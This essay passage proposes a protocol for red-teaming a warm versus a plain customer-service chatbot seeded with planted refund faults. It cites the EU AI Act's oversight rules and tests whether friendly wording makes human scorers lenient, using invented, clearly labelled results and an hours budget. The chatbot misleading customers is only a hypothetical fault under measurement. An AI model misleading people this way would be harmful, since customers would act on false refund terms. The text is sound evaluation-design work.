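Current rules address people's tendency to trust machines too much, but not their tendency to like them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as relying or over-relying on the system's output. An amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 also concerns oversight of a system in use, so it offers little to people who rate or attack a model during development.

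Awareness of bias is a weak safeguard. In follow-up surveys, Murrie and Boccaccini's experts often knew that allegiance was a problem in their field but had a "blind spot" about their own vulnerability to it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness for systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The decision then doesn't rest on one person's impression, though neither person is blinded.

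Practice is more developed in medicine, where reviewers who use Cochrane's standard tool for judging clinical trials consider whether a lack of blinding could have biased the results. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that reviewers keep doing this, despite their own findings. AI evaluators could report with each result whether the scorer knew the model's name, saw its original wording, had talked to it before, or had met the people who built it. This would take almost no extra work, and researchers could later compare the verdicts of scorers with and without each kind of exposure.

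### A protocol for one test

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a friendly customer-service chatbot misleads people about refunds. The team has a coordinator, four red-teamers, eight scorers and two editors. The coordinator knows where the planted faults are and never scores anything.

1. The coordinator writes the rubric before anyone talks to the chatbot. It defines a fault and describes five grades of severity, from none to critical.
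2. The coordinator prepares a warm and a plain version of the chatbot and plants ten faults in each, such as the wrong refund window for one product. Two red-teamers get one set of faults in the warm version and a second set in the plain version. The other two get the reverse.
3. Each red-teamer spends a day attacking each version, in random order, and hands in complete transcripts without comments.
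4. One editor rewrites the transcripts in a neutral style, and the other checks that every claim has survived.
5. Two scorers grade each conversation independently, one from the original and one from the rewrite. They highlight anything that looks wrong before they give a grade. The grade from the rewrite counts towards the verdict on accuracy, and the grade from the original counts towards the verdict on manner.
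6. If the two scorers' grades for accuracy differ by two levels or more, the coordinator draws lots for one person to argue that the fault is serious and another to argue that it is minor. Each writes up to 150 words in plain style, and a third person who hasn't worked on that conversation decides.

The developer still needs to measure whether warmth makes the scorers lenient. To test this, the coordinator writes 160 short excerpts, half of them with a known fault, and produces each one in a warm and a neutral wording. Every scorer grades each excerpt once, half of them in each wording. Scorers know that some excerpts contain planted faults, but not which ones or that the check concerns tone. Eight scorers produce 320 judgments of faulty excerpts in each wording, about the number needed in the earlier signal-detection example.

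These invented results show what leniency would look like, using the measures of discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) from that example:

| Wording | Faults missed | Sound excerpts flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 72 of 320 (22.5%) | 72 of 320 (22.5%) | 1.51 | 0.00 |
| Warm | 96 of 320 (30.0%) | 48 of 320 (15.0%) | 1.56 | 0.26 |

The scorers tell faulty excerpts from sound ones about equally well in both wordings, but they need more evidence before they object to a warm one. If they had missed more faults in the warm wording without flagging fewer sound excerpts, the friendly text would have been distracting them instead. The 7.5-point difference in missed faults is a little over two standard errors if we treat the judgments as independent. They aren't quite independent, because the same people and excerpts recur, so the analysis should compare each scorer's results across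 the two wordings.

The faults planted in the chatbot provide a similar check on the red-teamers, but a much weaker one. Four people with ten faults each have only 40 chances per version to catch or miss a fault. That is enough to detect a rise in the miss rate from 20% to about 50%, but a realistic effect would probably be far smaller. A developer would have to combine results from many tests before concluding that warmth doesn't make its red-teamers ease off.

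The hours below are rough assumptions for a test that produces 120 conversations.

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Writing the rubric and organising the test | 20 |
| Writing 160 excerpts in two wordings, at 15 minutes each | 40 |
| Red-teaming by four people for two days each | 64 |
| Rewriting and checking 120 conversations, at 10 minutes each | 20 |
| Scoring each conversation twice, at 15 minutes a time | 60 |
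| Scoring the excerpts (1,280 judgments, at 3 minutes each) | 64 |
| Settling 20 disputes, with three people for half an hour each | 30 |
| **Total** | **298** |

The full protocol takes nearly five times as long as the red-teaming alone. Measuring the scorers' leniency takes 104 of the 298 hours, but a developer wouldn't need to repeat it for every test, and new scorers could use the same excerpts. If the developer found no sign of leniency, it could stop rewriting transcripts for that group of scorers. A small team with little time could drop the paired arguments first, since the evidence for them is the least direct. It could keep the separate scorer and the neutral rewrite, which together add about 50 hours if only one person scores each conversation.
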